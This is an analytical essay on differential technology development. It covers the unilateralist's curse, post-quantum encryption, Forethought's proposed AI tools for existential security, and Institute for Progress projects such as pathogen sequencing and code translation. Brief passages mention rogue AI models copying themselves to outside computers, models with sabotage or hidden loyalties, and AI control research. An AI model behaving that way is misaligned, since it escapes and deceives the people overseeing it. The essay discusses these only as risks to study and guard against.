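The same arithmetic helps a protective project. If ten funders independently consider a new kind of air filter and each has only a 10% chance of backing it, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Sandberg calls this turning the curse into a blessing, and it is a good argument for having many different funders. If all ten follow the same expert's advice, they are effectively one funder and the chance drops to 10%.

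Slowing down a technology, by contrast, usually requires everybody to take part. If ten laboratories agree to pause dangerous research and each has a 90% chance of keeping its word, there is only a 35% chance that all of them do. Some protective projects have this problem too. Bostrom and colleagues point out that one country can block a treaty that every signatory has to ratify. One funder can start work on an air filter, but thousands of building owners have to install it before it protects many people.

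A project's only backer also cannot easily tell whether their judgment of it is right. Someone who funds a missile shield against everyone else's advice may be the only person to see its value, or the person who has overestimated it most. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors allow for this by assuming they are the most optimistic member of the group. In one version of their model, a sole decision-maker should go ahead with any project that looks better than nothing, but someone in a group of four should do so only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

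*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that deferring to the group would slow progress in most fields. It quotes the philosophers' admission that mavericks have often made important progress against the wishes of existing institutions. One commenter replies that the past is a poor guide now that inventions could "end the whole game". Both points are reasonable, but they apply to different projects. A funder who is wrong about an air filter wastes some money, so going ahead alone makes sense. A team with a self-spreading vaccine should be much slower to overrule everyone else, because the vaccine may be impossible to recall once released.

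### When technology can fix the problem

Even a technology that arrives on time may not solve the problem. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed three rules for judging when a technological fix is likely to work. *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, from ASU News, explains them by comparing vaccines with the teaching of reading.

1. The technology itself must contain most of what connects the problem to the solution. A vaccine does most of the work of preventing a disease, even in a badly run health system. A reading method depends on the teacher, the child and the school.
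2. People must be able to judge the results by fairly uncontroversial criteria. It is hard to argue with a steep fall in cases of a disease, whereas educators have disagreed about reading methods for a century.
3. Research should improve a standard technical core that already exists. Vaccine researchers have been building on the same basic idea for two centuries, but reading has no equivalent.

Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz suggest using the rules to screen technologies as one part of a larger decision. This seems wise, since a technology could pass all three and still be too expensive or come too late.

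Indoor air filters meet the rules fairly easily because they remove pathogens from the air, engineers can measure how many are left, and companies already make them. A missile shield may not meet the second rule because analysts disagree about whether it makes war more or less likely.

DTD often can't meet the third rule, because many of the dangers it addresses are so new that no standard protection exists. AI alignment is the clearest case, since researchers have no agreed core method to improve and no uncontroversial way to tell whether a very capable system is aligned. When a problem doesn't meet their rules, Sarewitz and Nelson advise treating research as a long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure. Alignment research may still deserve substantial funding, but nobody should plan on having the results by a particular date.

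### The trouble with general-purpose technologies

Sandberg also warns that DTD is less likely to work with general-purpose technologies, because their effects are unpredictable and often a complicated mix of good and bad. A funder can predict fairly well how a better system for screening DNA orders will be used, but funding a better general AI model may improve scams as well as screening, and have many other effects that nobody planned.

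*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why such technologies are hard to govern. When a technology has many possible uses, its risks depend mostly on how people later choose to use it, so restricting the technology itself can easily fail to address those risks. The article also criticizes labels such as "artificial intelligence" and "nanotechnology" for grouping together very different activities, which leads people to argue about the label rather than about any particular risk.

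The warning is that general-purpose technologies are hard to evaluate, which doesn't show that they increase risk. But it raises a difficulty for the case for developing safe superintelligence early, because superintelligence would be about as general as a technology can get. By Sandberg's criteria, it should therefore be among the hardest to judge in advance.

### A test case: post-quantum encryption

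Sandberg's example of encryption that can resist quantum computers does well on most of these tests. The danger was foreseeable from what a quantum computer can do. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently powerful one could break the public-key methods that computers use to set up secure connections, decades before anybody could build one. Sandberg's claim that nearly all current encryption would fail is a bit too sweeping, since methods that rely on a key both sides already share would hold up much better.

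The protection also acts directly on the problem by replacing the mathematics that a quantum computer could attack. It has a standard core to build on, because programmers can often swap one encryption method for another without redesigning the whole system. Because it is software, distributing it costs little. This defeated the American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, but it is an advantage when the aim is to get encryption to everybody.

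The second of Sarewitz and Nelson's rules is harder to satisfy, because nobody can test the new methods against a machine that doesn't exist yet. Cryptographers instead try to break them in every way they can think of. In 2022 two researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate that had survived several rounds of official review. This was embarrassing but also a sign that the process worked, since SIKE had not yet become a standard.

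The US standards agency NIST asked for proposals in 2016 and published its first three finished standards in August 2024. Nobody had to slow down quantum computing for this to happen. As of 2026, the bigger job is getting people to use the standards. Google's Chrome browser moved quickly, using one of the new methods by default from 2024 without its users having to do anything. Older equipment and large organisations take much longer, and in 2022 the US government gave itself until 2035 to move most of its systems over.

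Adoption also needs cooperation, because both ends of a connection have to support the new method. If 80% of browsers and 80% of websites support it, and the two are independent, only 64% of connections are protected.

The deadline for switching comes before a powerful enough quantum computer exists, because attackers can store messages now and decrypt them later. Suppose a hospital takes ten years to switch, its records have to stay secret for 25 years, and the computer arrives in 20 years. The hospital finishes switching ten years before the computer arrives, but every record it sent during the switch will still be sensitive then, and anyone who kept copies will be able to read them.

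## Forethought's list of AI tools

Post-quantum encryption protects against one well-understood danger. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue for speeding up a much wider range of protections, all of them uses of AI. They wrote it for Forethought, a research organisation that studies how people should handle very fast AI progress. They consider that progress the greatest driver of existential risk today, but think AI could also help people deal with that risk.

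Forethought lists nine kinds of AI tool in three groups. One group would help people judge what is happening and what to do about it, another would help them reach and keep agreements, and the third targets particular risks such as pandemics.

### Tools for judgement

AI forecasting tools would estimate when new technologies will arrive and what their strategic effects will be. This would lower the risk that a government or company makes a disastrous decision because it failed to anticipate a development. If rivals trust the same forecaster, their expectations could also become more similar. Suppose two countries each believe the other is a year away from a decisive new weapon. A forecast of ten years from a system with a strong record would give both less reason to rush, though a forecast of six months would give them more.

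Tools for "collective epistemics" would check facts and rate how truthful other AI systems are. They address misplaced trust, which can make people ignore a real warning or abandon a good agreement. In a podcast interview with her colleague Fin Moorhouse, Vaintrob suggests a tool that grades pundits' statements and publishes their track records. She worries that nobody would look at it, so she would rather improve the platforms people already use. For example, a benchmark could measure how much better informed people are after talking to a chatbot, and companies might compete to score well.

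AI for philosophy would help people reflect on moral questions or work on those questions itself, lowering the risk that humanity commits a terrible moral error without noticing. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that a superintelligent system with poor philosophical foundations could itself go badly wrong. Philosophers don't agree on how to recognise a right answer, so AI for philosophy fits poorly with Sarewitz and Nelson's rule that people must be able to judge the results.

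None of these three tools fits the 2022 categories of safety, defensive and substitute technologies very well. A forecast lowers risk only by changing what people decide, not by modifying a pathogen, shielding anyone from it or replacing it. This is closer to Bostrom's 2002 list, which included information technology because it could make people smarter.

### Tools for coordination

The second group of tools is for coordination problems. For example, every AI developer might prefer that they all slow down, but still refuse to slow down alone.

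Automated negotiation tools would search for agreements that leave everyone better off. In the version Vaintrob describes, each party has an AI delegate that works from the party's preferences and its limits on what to reveal. The delegates test a huge number of proposals and return a promising one for people to accept or reject. Human negotiators can usually manage only a few rounds. A treaty covering ten issues with three options each has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible packages, and a team of diplomats will seriously consider perhaps a dozen.

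Parties could also tell a neutral AI mediator secrets that they won't tell each other. But Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* acknowledges that, by known impossibility theorems, parties will sometimes gain by lying to the mediator. Suppose a seller would accept 40 for something that is worth 60 to the buyer, and the mediator sets the price halfway between the figures they report. If both are honest, the price is 50 and each gains 10. If the buyer claims it is worth only 44, the price falls to 42 and the buyer gains 18. If the seller also lies and demands 56, there is no deal and neither gains anything. Good design can reduce the incentive to lie but can't always remove it.

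Treaty verification tools would help when all parties like an agreement but don't trust each other to keep it. For example, a country might promise not to use its AI chips to train a certain kind of system, and want to prove that it is keeping its word without revealing what the chips are doing. The other side could send an AI inspector that examines everything, reports only whether the country is complying, and then has its memory erased. This would make a treaty to slow a dangerous race less likely to fail for lack of trust. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that sufficiently robust systems could even enforce some provisions.

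Both countries would have to trust a lot of technology. The inspected country would need to believe that the inspector can't leak anything, and the other country would need to believe that the inspector saw the real data centre and not a fake.

Forethought's third coordination tool is structured transparency, which lets someone get the answer to a narrow question about private information without seeing the rest. For example, AI monitors could check that nobody is building an extremely destructive weapon without any official reading people's messages. This is a more careful version of the surveillance on Bostrom's list, and it partly addresses Nielsen's worry about who would control that surveillance. But somebody still has to choose the questions, and they could probably use the same monitors to find people who are planning a protest.

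Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that coordination tools can do harm. A small group could use them to take and keep power, and humanity could commit itself to choices before it is wise enough to make them. They are especially worried about tools for making binding commitments, because such tools also make threats more believable. In the interview, Moorhouse gives the example of a government that connects a language model to the news and has it retaliate automatically if a rival does something forbidden. Vaintrob replies that someone could then tamper with the news.

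### Tools for particular risks

In automated safety research, AI systems would do some of the work of making AI safe, including alignment theory, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do). AI could also automate research into more capable AI, and people could lose control if capabilities advance faster than safety. Safety research might keep up if it is automated early enough. Alignment could then change from a problem nobody can solve in time to one that depends on how much computing power people devote to it.

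AI tools for information security would make powerful models harder to steal. Fewer organisations would then have them, which could make it easier to agree not to race. Better security could also stop a rogue model from copying itself to outside computers. Moorhouse doubts that this field needs help, because AI companies will pay enormous sums to protect themselves. Vaintrob answers that governments clearly spend too little on security and that biology companies may too. This reply is reasonable, and it usefully narrows the item to better security for organisations that won't buy enough of it.

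Monitoring for pandemic pathogens covers two tools. One screens orders for synthetic DNA so that attackers can't easily make a new virus, and the other looks for early signs that a dangerous virus is spreading. Early detection helps because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days sooner means catching it at one-eighth the size.

The biological tools fit the 2022 categories well (disease surveillance, for instance, is a defensive technology), and their effect on risk is the easiest to judge.

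### How to speed a tool up

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt don't expect anyone to speed up an AI application by decades, because companies will probably build most useful ones eventually. They expect the most profitable or fashionable tools to arrive only weeks or a few months sooner. They think speedups of many months or even years may be possible for tools that have weak commercial incentives or are harder to imagine.

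Vaintrob describes the aim as shortening the time between AI models becoming able to do something and people having a usable product. She and Cotton-Barratt leave out learning algorithms and most model designs, because improving them tends to speed up every application at once. They propose working on four other things.

**Task data.** A model needs examples of good work, but many important tasks have few. People could collect records of bad decisions to help AI systems catch similar mistakes, or save the notes and conversations behind a research paper as well as the paper. Forecasting poses a problem because a model's internet training data may already include the outcomes of past events. Vaintrob suggests collecting dated records of obscure events, such as small-city developments that nobody tracks elsewhere.

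Data work includes building tests, which developers can use to measure progress and often to train a model to score higher. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, improved by playing itself because a computer can tell who won, but a peace treaty is much harder to score. A test can also speed up progress on abilities that nobody meant to advance, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer tests that do this less.

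**Scaffolding** is the software around a model that lets it carry out a task, for example by giving it tools, breaking the job into steps and checking the results. Vaintrob recalls a study by Epoch AI, a research group, in which better scaffolding, together with better prompts and extra training on a task, fairly easily matched the effect of using 5 to 30 times more computing power in the original training. The next generation of models may make a particular scaffold useless, but it could still matter if it works during a crisis or helps produce better data.

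**Compute.** Once AI systems do much of the research in a field, progress will depend heavily on how much computing power they have. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore want to persuade company leaders and governments in advance to give some of it to protective work.

**Adoption.** A tool may go unused because its interface is bad, people don't trust it or an office's rules forbid it. Vaintrob imagines an excellent AI adviser that no one uses. People can build a version with better privacy, earn a reputation for reliability or help an institution prepare to adopt the tool. Vaintrob thinks slow institutions and decisions about compute are among the things people will most likely wish they had started on earlier.

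### When the work is wasted

A change in how AI works can make the effort spent on these tools pointless. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the example of older machine-translation tools, which deep learning made obsolete. A new model might not work with a tool built for its predecessor, or might do the job without one. Vaintrob compares some current work to digging a hole by hand when an excavator is on its way.

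The appendices recommend aiming for benefits in the near future, which is easier to predict, and preferring work that will stay useful when models change. A good dataset is a safer choice than a scaffold fitted to one model's quirks, because people can probably use the data to train or test the next model too, although a new training method might need a different kind of data.

The market can also cancel out the benefit of this work. If a charity funds a forecasting company, a commercial investor who would have funded it may put the money elsewhere. Or AI may soon make the tool so cheap to build that a year of early effort gains very little. But according to the appendices, markets can take a year or two to adjust, and funders can choose tools the market neglects or work that AI will be slow to automate, such as biological experiments, which must wait for organisms to grow.

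Another worry is that building these tools could speed up AI in general. A negotiation tool probably has little effect beyond adding some hype and drawing some talented people away from other AI work. Automated research could have a larger effect, because methods that speed up one field may help another. For such tools, the appendices compare the benefit of having the tool sooner with the benefit of the extra time to prepare if nobody builds it. They give no numbers, and people who disagree about how dangerous faster AI is will disagree about which benefit is larger.

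### How the agenda relates to DTD

Forethought presents the agenda as one part of differential technology development (DTD). Applied to AI, DTD can mean speeding up or slowing down either applications or the underlying "paradigms", the basic ways of building AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt work only on speeding up applications. The agenda overlaps with defensive acceleration, a programme that covers more than AI and focuses less on existential risk.

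Work on paradigms would aim to help safer kinds of AI succeed. For example, an agent built from a language model and scaffolding may be easier to inspect than one trained end to end to complete a task. According to the appendices, this work could have lasting effects because people build on whatever came before. But competing with the large companies that develop the dominant methods could be very expensive, and the work might speed up AI in general more than work on an application would.

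The appendices' reasons for preferring speeding up to slowing down are much the same as Sandberg's. Vaintrob accepts that the unilateralist's curse still applies. The curse matters most for the coordination tools, in which she and Cotton-Barratt see serious dangers, so the claim that anyone can simply build them is a bit too simple.

### Can a few months change the order?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small speed-up could mean a protection arrives before the danger it guards against. They don't calculate how likely this is, but a simple model with invented numbers gives some idea.

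Suppose people expect the protection to arrive $m$ months after the danger. The true gap is uncertain, and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ months. If somebody brings the protection forward by $s$ months, the chance that it comes first is

$$P=\Phi\left(\frac{s-m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. With an expected delay of three months and a spread of six, the protection comes first 31% of the time. A four-month speed-up raises this to 57%.

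| Expected delay $m$ | Spread $\sigma$ | Protection first, no speed-up | Protection first, four-month speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | 7% | 69% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 31% | 57% |
| 3 months | 24 months | 45% | 52% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 2% | 9% |
| 24 months | 6 months | Under 0.01% | 0.04% |

The claim is therefore true when the protection and the danger arrive close together and people can predict both arrivals fairly well. If the protection is two years behind, speeding it up by four months would hardly help it arrive first. If nobody can predict the gap to within a couple of years, the speed-up adds only seven percentage points to the chance that the protection arrives first. That is a much more modest claim, but the speed-up could still be good value if the danger is a pandemic and the tool costs a few million dollars.

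It is also optimistic to assume that the danger's date stays fixed. If the same work brings the danger forward by two months, the protection gains only two months relative to it, and the chance falls from 57% to 43%. If the danger's date does stay fixed but the protection arrives only one month sooner, which is realistic for a commercially popular tool, the chance is 37%.

A tool should count as having arrived only once it is in use. Suppose a monitoring system is invented three months late on average, and hospitals then need another nine months to adopt it. The expected delay is then 12 months, and the four-month speed-up raises the chance that the system is in use in time from 2% to 9%. In this case, halving the adoption time would do slightly more good than speeding up the invention.

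Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out in a footnote that timing matters as well as order. A tool may need to arrive early enough for people to build other things on it. And when AI is improving quickly, a few months can make a large difference in quality. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, a tool that lags eight months behind the best models can handle tasks only a quarter as long.

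### How firm are the priorities?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt base their groups on what humanity must do to survive a major challenge: identify the problem and possible strategies, agree on a strategy, and carry it out. This is a sensible way to organise the list, but it excludes very little, because almost any useful tool helps somebody understand, agree or act.

They don't score or rank the nine items. In the interview, Vaintrob calls the third group "slightly the cop-out cluster", since it amounts to helping people with whatever important work they are already doing. She excludes some applications, such as AI for medicine and for tutoring children, which she considers beneficial but less urgent. She also mentions a second test, whether outsiders can do much to speed up a tool's development. That test favours public goods and tools for users with little money to spend on technology, such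 as government officials.

The two tests can conflict. Information security for AI companies is very important but already attracts a lot of money, while a tool for a small government office may be neglected because it doesn't matter much. A ranking would need to combine importance with the likely speed-up, and Vaintrob says better prioritisation is one of the things she most wants from further work.

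Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that perhaps 30% of people in the existential-risk field should focus on these tools now, and that more than half could reasonably do so once the tools become important. They argue that many people can work in parallel on different tools, whereas people in politics often compete for the same few opportunities for influence. This area of work is also new, and AI may advance faster than governments can respond.

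These are good reasons for some people to move, but they don't justify 30% rather than 10% or 50%. Vaintrob calls 30% a loose number meant to give a sense of their view. She guesses that it would mean about five times as many people as now, depending on how one defines the work, which puts the current share at around 6%.

One early reader preferred a figure closer to 5%, which would mean no expansion if Vaintrob's guess is right. The reader argued that companies would build most of the judgement and coordination tools anyway, since politicians want better predictions and businesses want help with mergers. The reader therefore thought that people worried about existential risk should concentrate on automating research into AI safety, governance and strategy, where commercial incentives are weaker and their knowledge is more useful.

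Forethought's side replied that it doesn't matter if a market will eventually exist, because the aim is to gain a few months. The most valuable versions may also not be the most profitable, and a tool for company mergers isn't automatically good at arms control. Forethought's side added that the reader's argument applies to safety research too, since whoever is winning the AI race has an obvious interest in automating it. This is fair, though the winning company may still spend less on safety than everyone else would like.

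They also disagreed about data. The reader thought it would be enough to gather safety researchers' notes and drafts when needed, because most people never delete them. The reply was that this would miss the reasoning of clever people in other fields and the records of international negotiators, and that finding ways for AI to generate its own practice data, as AlphaGo did, may be more valuable.

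Another reader had trouble fitting ideas into the three groups. Monitoring AI companies, for example, both informs people and helps them act together. The reader used the particular-risks group for research into whether AI systems can suffer, but admitted that this research wasn't the main point of existential security. The reader also noticed some tension between calling the groups just one way to divide the subject and guessing that the highest priorities all fall inside them.

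It does not matter that some tools belong in two groups. The same reader raised the more serious problem that people could come to depend on AI for forecasts, negotiation and security all at once. If the tools use the same unreliable model, they may all fail together, including the forecasting tool that people may have been relying on to warn them.

### What Forethought has added since

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (early 2026) is longer and more concrete than earlier lists. It describes 19 technologies, including software that flags persuasive but misleading sentences, a "guardian angel" that warns people before they do something they will regret, and a search engine that returns forecasts as good as a superforecaster's.

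The sketches cover judgement and coordination but have no group for particular risks, so biological monitoring and automated safety research don't appear. They include personalised learning, which is hard to reconcile with Vaintrob's earlier decision to leave out tutoring. Each tool may be worth having, but the link to existential risk has become less direct. For example, a better-educated public might choose better leaders, who might handle AI more wisely, but each of these steps could fail.

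The philosopher William MacAskill and Moorhouse published "Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness" in March 2026. *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, the version in Forethought's newsletter, lists eight projects, roughly in order of how much they excite its authors, and notes that colleagues disagree about both the choice of projects and their order.

Three of the eight projects are mainly AI tools. The second project on the list is automated macrostrategy, meaning AI that can reason about very large questions, such as which new technologies are dangerous or what rights digital beings should have. The fifth and sixth are tools for collective epistemics and for coordination. The other projects mostly create organisations to evaluate AI models' character, check models for sabotage and hidden loyalties, make deals with possibly misaligned AI systems, study the governance of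 space, and unite machine-learning researchers behind common red lines.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that getting automated macrostrategy even three to six months earlier could be "a huge deal". That is roughly the speed-up calculated above, so its value again depends on how close the race is. Like Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, they want training data, tests and scaffolding. They also want advance access to the best models and a willingness to spend far more than $100 million on running them.

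Getting training data is the hard part, because there are few examples of excellent strategic thinking and the people who grade a model's answers may not recognise it. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues have assembled a set of conceptual arguments with ratings from thoughtful people, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think useful training would probably need dozens of times as many human ratings.

The newsletter also gives a better explanation of how fact-checking might work. If public figures know that software will check their claims and display their records, they have a reason to mislead people less. The tool could then help even people who never use it, if enough voters or customers punish a bad record.

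Cotton-Barratt's later *Three types of automated alignment work*, which Forethought's *Our research* summarises, distinguishes running experiments, improving the theory of what alignment should achieve, and making a particular system more aligned. This usefully corrects the 2025 list, which mostly treated safety research as one item, because an AI that runs experiments quickly may still have poor judgement about which ones matter.

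### What people have built and tested

As of late 2026, some of the tools exist in early forms, but the most ambitious ones are still designs. Information security tools are among the furthest along. Systems such as Google's Big Sleep already find real software flaws, although a company protecting its models also has to guard against bribed employees and stolen passwords.

Among the coordination tools, group facilitation has the best evidence. According to Forethought, test participants found value in the Habermas Machine, a 2024 system that drafts statements a divided group might accept. A service called Chord also offers AI facilitation. Forethought orders its six main coordination technologies roughly by how achievable they are with current methods.

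| Tool | What current systems can do | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Group facilitation | Collect views and propose common ground | Protection against users who lie or manipulate the system |
| Automated negotiation | Handle experiments with low stakes | Strong security, and delegates that serve a person's real interests |
| Arbitration | Read contracts and explain a basic judgment | A way to weigh conflicting evidence, and proof of neutrality |
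| Matching people with shared interests | Build and compare profiles | A balance between privacy and preventing criminal collusion |
| Oversight of public institutions | Compare claims with records fairly reliably | Very few false alarms, and legal access to data |
| Confidential verification | Perhaps support early trials in legal or financial audits | Very high reliability, and trustworthy hardware |

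An oversight system can be "fairly reliable" and still raise too many false alarms. If it checks a million honest records and wrongly flags one in a thousand, officials have to investigate 1,000 innocent cases. That error rate might be tolerable if an auditor with a large staff reviews the flags, but not if the system publishes its accusations automatically.

In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, the British research funder ARIA describes a project it supported, in which Samuele Marro and his team study whether AI agents that don't trust one another can design, negotiate and follow the rules of a deal. Such a deal is closer to a contract between two pieces of software than to a treaty between two governments, but an agent should be able to keep a simple agreement before it represents a foreign ministry.

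Confidential verification is last in the table, yet it is probably the tool that an agreement to slow down AI would need most. One approach uses cryptography that lets a computer work on data without revealing it. ARIA judges this "not practical yet for many applications", though it is improving quickly. Another uses secure chips that can prove which program they are running. Neither would show that a country had given the inspector all of its records, so someone would still have to look for undeclared data centres.

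## The Institute for Progress list of AI projects

Forethought's sketches mostly leave open who would build each tool and what it would cost. *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection of 16 project proposals from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, is more practical. Its security proposals typically name an agency to do the work, a timetable and a budget. The collection came out in August, with one proposal added in September. The institute files nine of the proposals under science and seven under security.

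### Why the institute expects markets to fall short

In the introduction, "Preparing for Launch", the Institute for Progress argues that companies won't build some of the most useful things AI makes possible, or won't build them soon enough. Software that checks whether published studies replicate would benefit all of science, but few people would pay for it. Drugs that nobody can patent and a lot of protective work have the same problem. If a coding model helps criminals break into a water company's computers, the company and its customers bear most of the damage, rather than the model's developer. The institute points out that no law of economics or computer science makes defensive capabilities grow as fast as offensive ones.

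It also faults AI safety researchers for giving too little thought to what people should do if dangerous capabilities spread widely. This is close to Bostrom's pessimism about bans. The institute still supports American export controls on AI technology, but it expects them to preserve only a temporary lead and wants the United States to use that lead to build the right things.

AI also improves unevenly, which the institute calls a "jagged frontier". Progress is fastest in fields where people can easily turn knowledge into data for a model, check its answers quickly and use the results immediately. Programming does well on all three, while particle physics does badly because new data come from slow and expensive experiments.

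This unevenness helps predict which dangers and protections will arrive early. In cybersecurity, defenders can deploy new AI skills about as quickly as attackers can, so the institute thinks speeding up defence may be enough. In parts of biology, protections such as germ-killing ultraviolet light are slow to install compared with how fast the worst pandemics spread, so the institute also wants companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and customers.

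People can also act too early. Proving mathematically that all the software in critical infrastructure is secure would have been extremely expensive in 2025, but better AI could suddenly make it affordable. The institute would rather track AI's progress and fix slow government purchasing rules now, so that agencies can move quickly once the work becomes affordable.

The institute draws on DTD but criticises the original version for considering the risks of new technologies and not their benefits. It cites an estimate by Jacob Trefethen, who makes grants in global health, that a set of achievable medical technologies would save about 3.6 million lives a year. Getting them all one month sooner would therefore save about 300,000 people. The estimate is a good reason to care about progress, but the criticism is a bit unfair to Bostrom, whose 2002 definition included speeding up beneficial technologies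 in general. The criticism fits the narrower 2022 principle better.

In the introduction, the institute also argues that the United States has both the power and the responsibility to shape AI, and warns of what China would do instead. A Chinese think tank could accept the same economic argument and write a very different list.

### The protective projects

Seven of the proposals are meant to reduce a large risk and have a reasonably full plan.

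| Project | Data or infrastructure needed | Proposed cost | Duration | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting new pathogens | Genetic data from travellers, aircraft and patients | Up to $100 million a year | 2–3 years to build | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |
| Rewriting open-source code | AI translation tools, tests and expert reviewers | $100 million | 3–5 years | A new non-profit |
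| Helping cyber defenders | Early access to AI models, new security tools | $2.4 billion, plus free or cheap AI from companies | 3 years | Non-profits and companies, coordinated by the White House |
| Protecting AI developers from states | Secure chips, software and data centres | No total; tens of billions for full-scale data centres | 2–3 years for the first push | The White House, with defence, intelligence and other agencies |
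| Testing models for sabotage | Attack exercises, detection tools | $250 million for a pilot | Not fixed for the pilot | A new office under the Defense and Commerce departments |
| Mathematical proof | A library of mathematics that computers can check | $112.5 million | 5 years | Mathematics institutes chosen by contest |
| Mapping brains for AI alignment | Microscopes, tissue samples, image analysis | $150 million | 5 years | A new non-profit backed by the National Science Foundation |

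An eighth project, proposed by Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, would build privacy-protecting verification into AI hardware. It belongs in the same category as Forethought's tools for confidential verification.

### Finding a pathogen nobody has seen before

Laboratories usually look for pathogens with PCR tests, which use probes that stick only to the genome of a pathogen chosen in advance. These tests detect influenza well but frequently miss new viruses. In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Simon Grimm proposes that the CDC use metagenomic sequencing, which breaks all the DNA and RNA in a sample into short fragments and reads them. A computer compares these "reads" with databases of known organisms. Reads that match nothing could come from a new threat, though most will come from harmless, uncatalogued microbes.

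Grimm would spend $80 million on three kinds of sample. The detection thresholds come partly from his simulations.

| Sample | Cost | What it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Nasal swabs from travellers at 20 US airports | $44 million | A new respiratory pathogen before it infects 0.015% of air travellers |
| Pooled wastewater from aircraft at six airports | $10 million | A different set of pathogens before they infect 0.04% of travellers |
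| Samples from patients who tested negative for known respiratory pathogens | $26 million | Pathogens that make people ill quickly |

The CDC already collects samples of all three kinds, but its funding covers only tests for particular pathogens. Grimm observes in *Accelerating the Defensive Deployment of Pathogen Sequencing* that no American government programme uses metagenomic sequencing at scale, even though American companies dominate the market for it.

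The system can miss a virus in several ways, such as by not sampling anyone who is infected. If 0.015% of travellers carry the virus, 5,000 random swabs have a 53% chance of including at least one carrier, and 20,000 swabs have a 95% chance.

Even a sample that contains the virus may yield no reads from it. This is a bigger problem for wastewater, where pathogens are more dilute. If a share $f$ of the fragments in a sample are viral and the laboratory reads $N$ fragments, the chance of seeing no viral ones is about $e^{-Nf}$. If one fragment in 100 million is viral, that chance is 37% with 100 million reads. With ten billion reads, the laboratory should see about 100 viral fragments, which would also help it identify them.

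If the virus's share of the reads rises in proportion to cases, and cases double every four days, reading ten times as many fragments should reveal the virus about 13 days sooner. At that rate, an outbreak takes between five and six days to grow from 0.015% of travellers to 0.04%. Laboratory speed also matters, because such an outbreak grows by 41% in two days. Grimm wants results from swabs within a day and from wastewater within two.

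The AI mainly picks out the few reads worth a closer look. In Grimm's scenario, a model trains on months of past data to learn what normally appears in aircraft sewage. It then scans billions of new reads a day and flags a few hundred. If it flags 300 out of two billion, that is about one read in seven million.

A second model, similar to AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of the proteins that the flagged reads encode. An AI agent runs further analyses, dismisses most reads as harmless and refers any alarming ones to a person. In Grimm's example, one read matches no known pathogen, but its protein closely resembles the one that influenza viruses use to infect cells.

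Grimm says it is hard to predict which use of AI will work best here, so he would collect the data first and let many groups experiment. He compares this to weather forecasting, where the government built the radars and shared the data, and private companies developed better forecasts than the government could have produced alone. Under his plan, the CDC would publish its sequencing data within 24 hours. The health department would set rules for removing human DNA and recording when and where each sample was collected, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, would fund new detection methods.

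The dataset also has to exist before the outbreak. A model needs data from ordinary months to learn what is normal, and if the records begin once a virus is already spreading, it may learn to treat the virus as normal. A funder who waits until the danger is obvious will be too late to collect that earlier data.

Testing travellers gives poor early warning of a virus that starts spreading inside the United States, and patients' samples help only once people feel ill enough to see a doctor. None of the three budget items covers the national wastewater system, which serves more than 100 million people. Early detection also does little good unless officials act on it.

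Still, the system looks cheap, since Grimm thinks early detection could prevent hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Even if the damage were only $100 billion, spending $100 million a year would be worthwhile if the system had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of preventing that damage.

### Fixing software before attackers get to it

Languages such as C and C++ let programs misuse a computer's memory, and by one estimate such errors cause about 70% of the vulnerabilities in code written in them. In *The Great Refactor* (2025), Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry propose using AI to translate widely used open-source code into Rust, which rules out most of these errors. Volunteers maintain much of this code and lack the resources to rewrite it. DARPA's TRACTOR programme is developing translation methods, and Bradley and Sastry's project would apply the best ones to 100 million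 lines of code before 2030.

The $100 million budget works out to a dollar per line of code. Bradley and Sastry think that with current AI, checking a translation takes longer than producing it. Much of the money would therefore pay experts to choose which code to translate, confirm that the new version behaves like the old one and persuade people to adopt it. They expect the project to need little basic research and advise against elaborate scaffolding, since better models will probably solve many of the remaining problems.

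The project's ideal candidates for translation are libraries that are important, neglected and well tested. But neglected code often has poor tests, so the libraries that most need translating may be the hardest to translate safely.

Bradley and Sastry estimate savings of about $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, that each exploited vulnerability costs $4.8 million, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. Avoiding one saves about $27,000 on average. To reach $2 billion, the 100 million lines would need to contain roughly 100,000 vulnerabilities, or one per thousand lines, and 70% of them would need to be memory errors. If the true rate were a tenth of that, the project would save only about twice what it costs. Bradley and Sastry acknowledge that the project also wouldn't stop attackers from switching to other methods, such as tricking employees.

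Miles Brundage's proposal, *Operation Patchlight* (2025), covers vulnerabilities of every kind. AI companies would give maintainers of open-source code early access to each new generation of models, free or at a low price. The government and philanthropists would spend $1.4 billion helping non-profits use that access to find and fix flaws. Another $1 billion would pay for AI assistants for the small, overworked teams that look after computers in places like hospitals and power plants. AI companies would also provide free or discounted AI worth at least $1 billion a year for five years.

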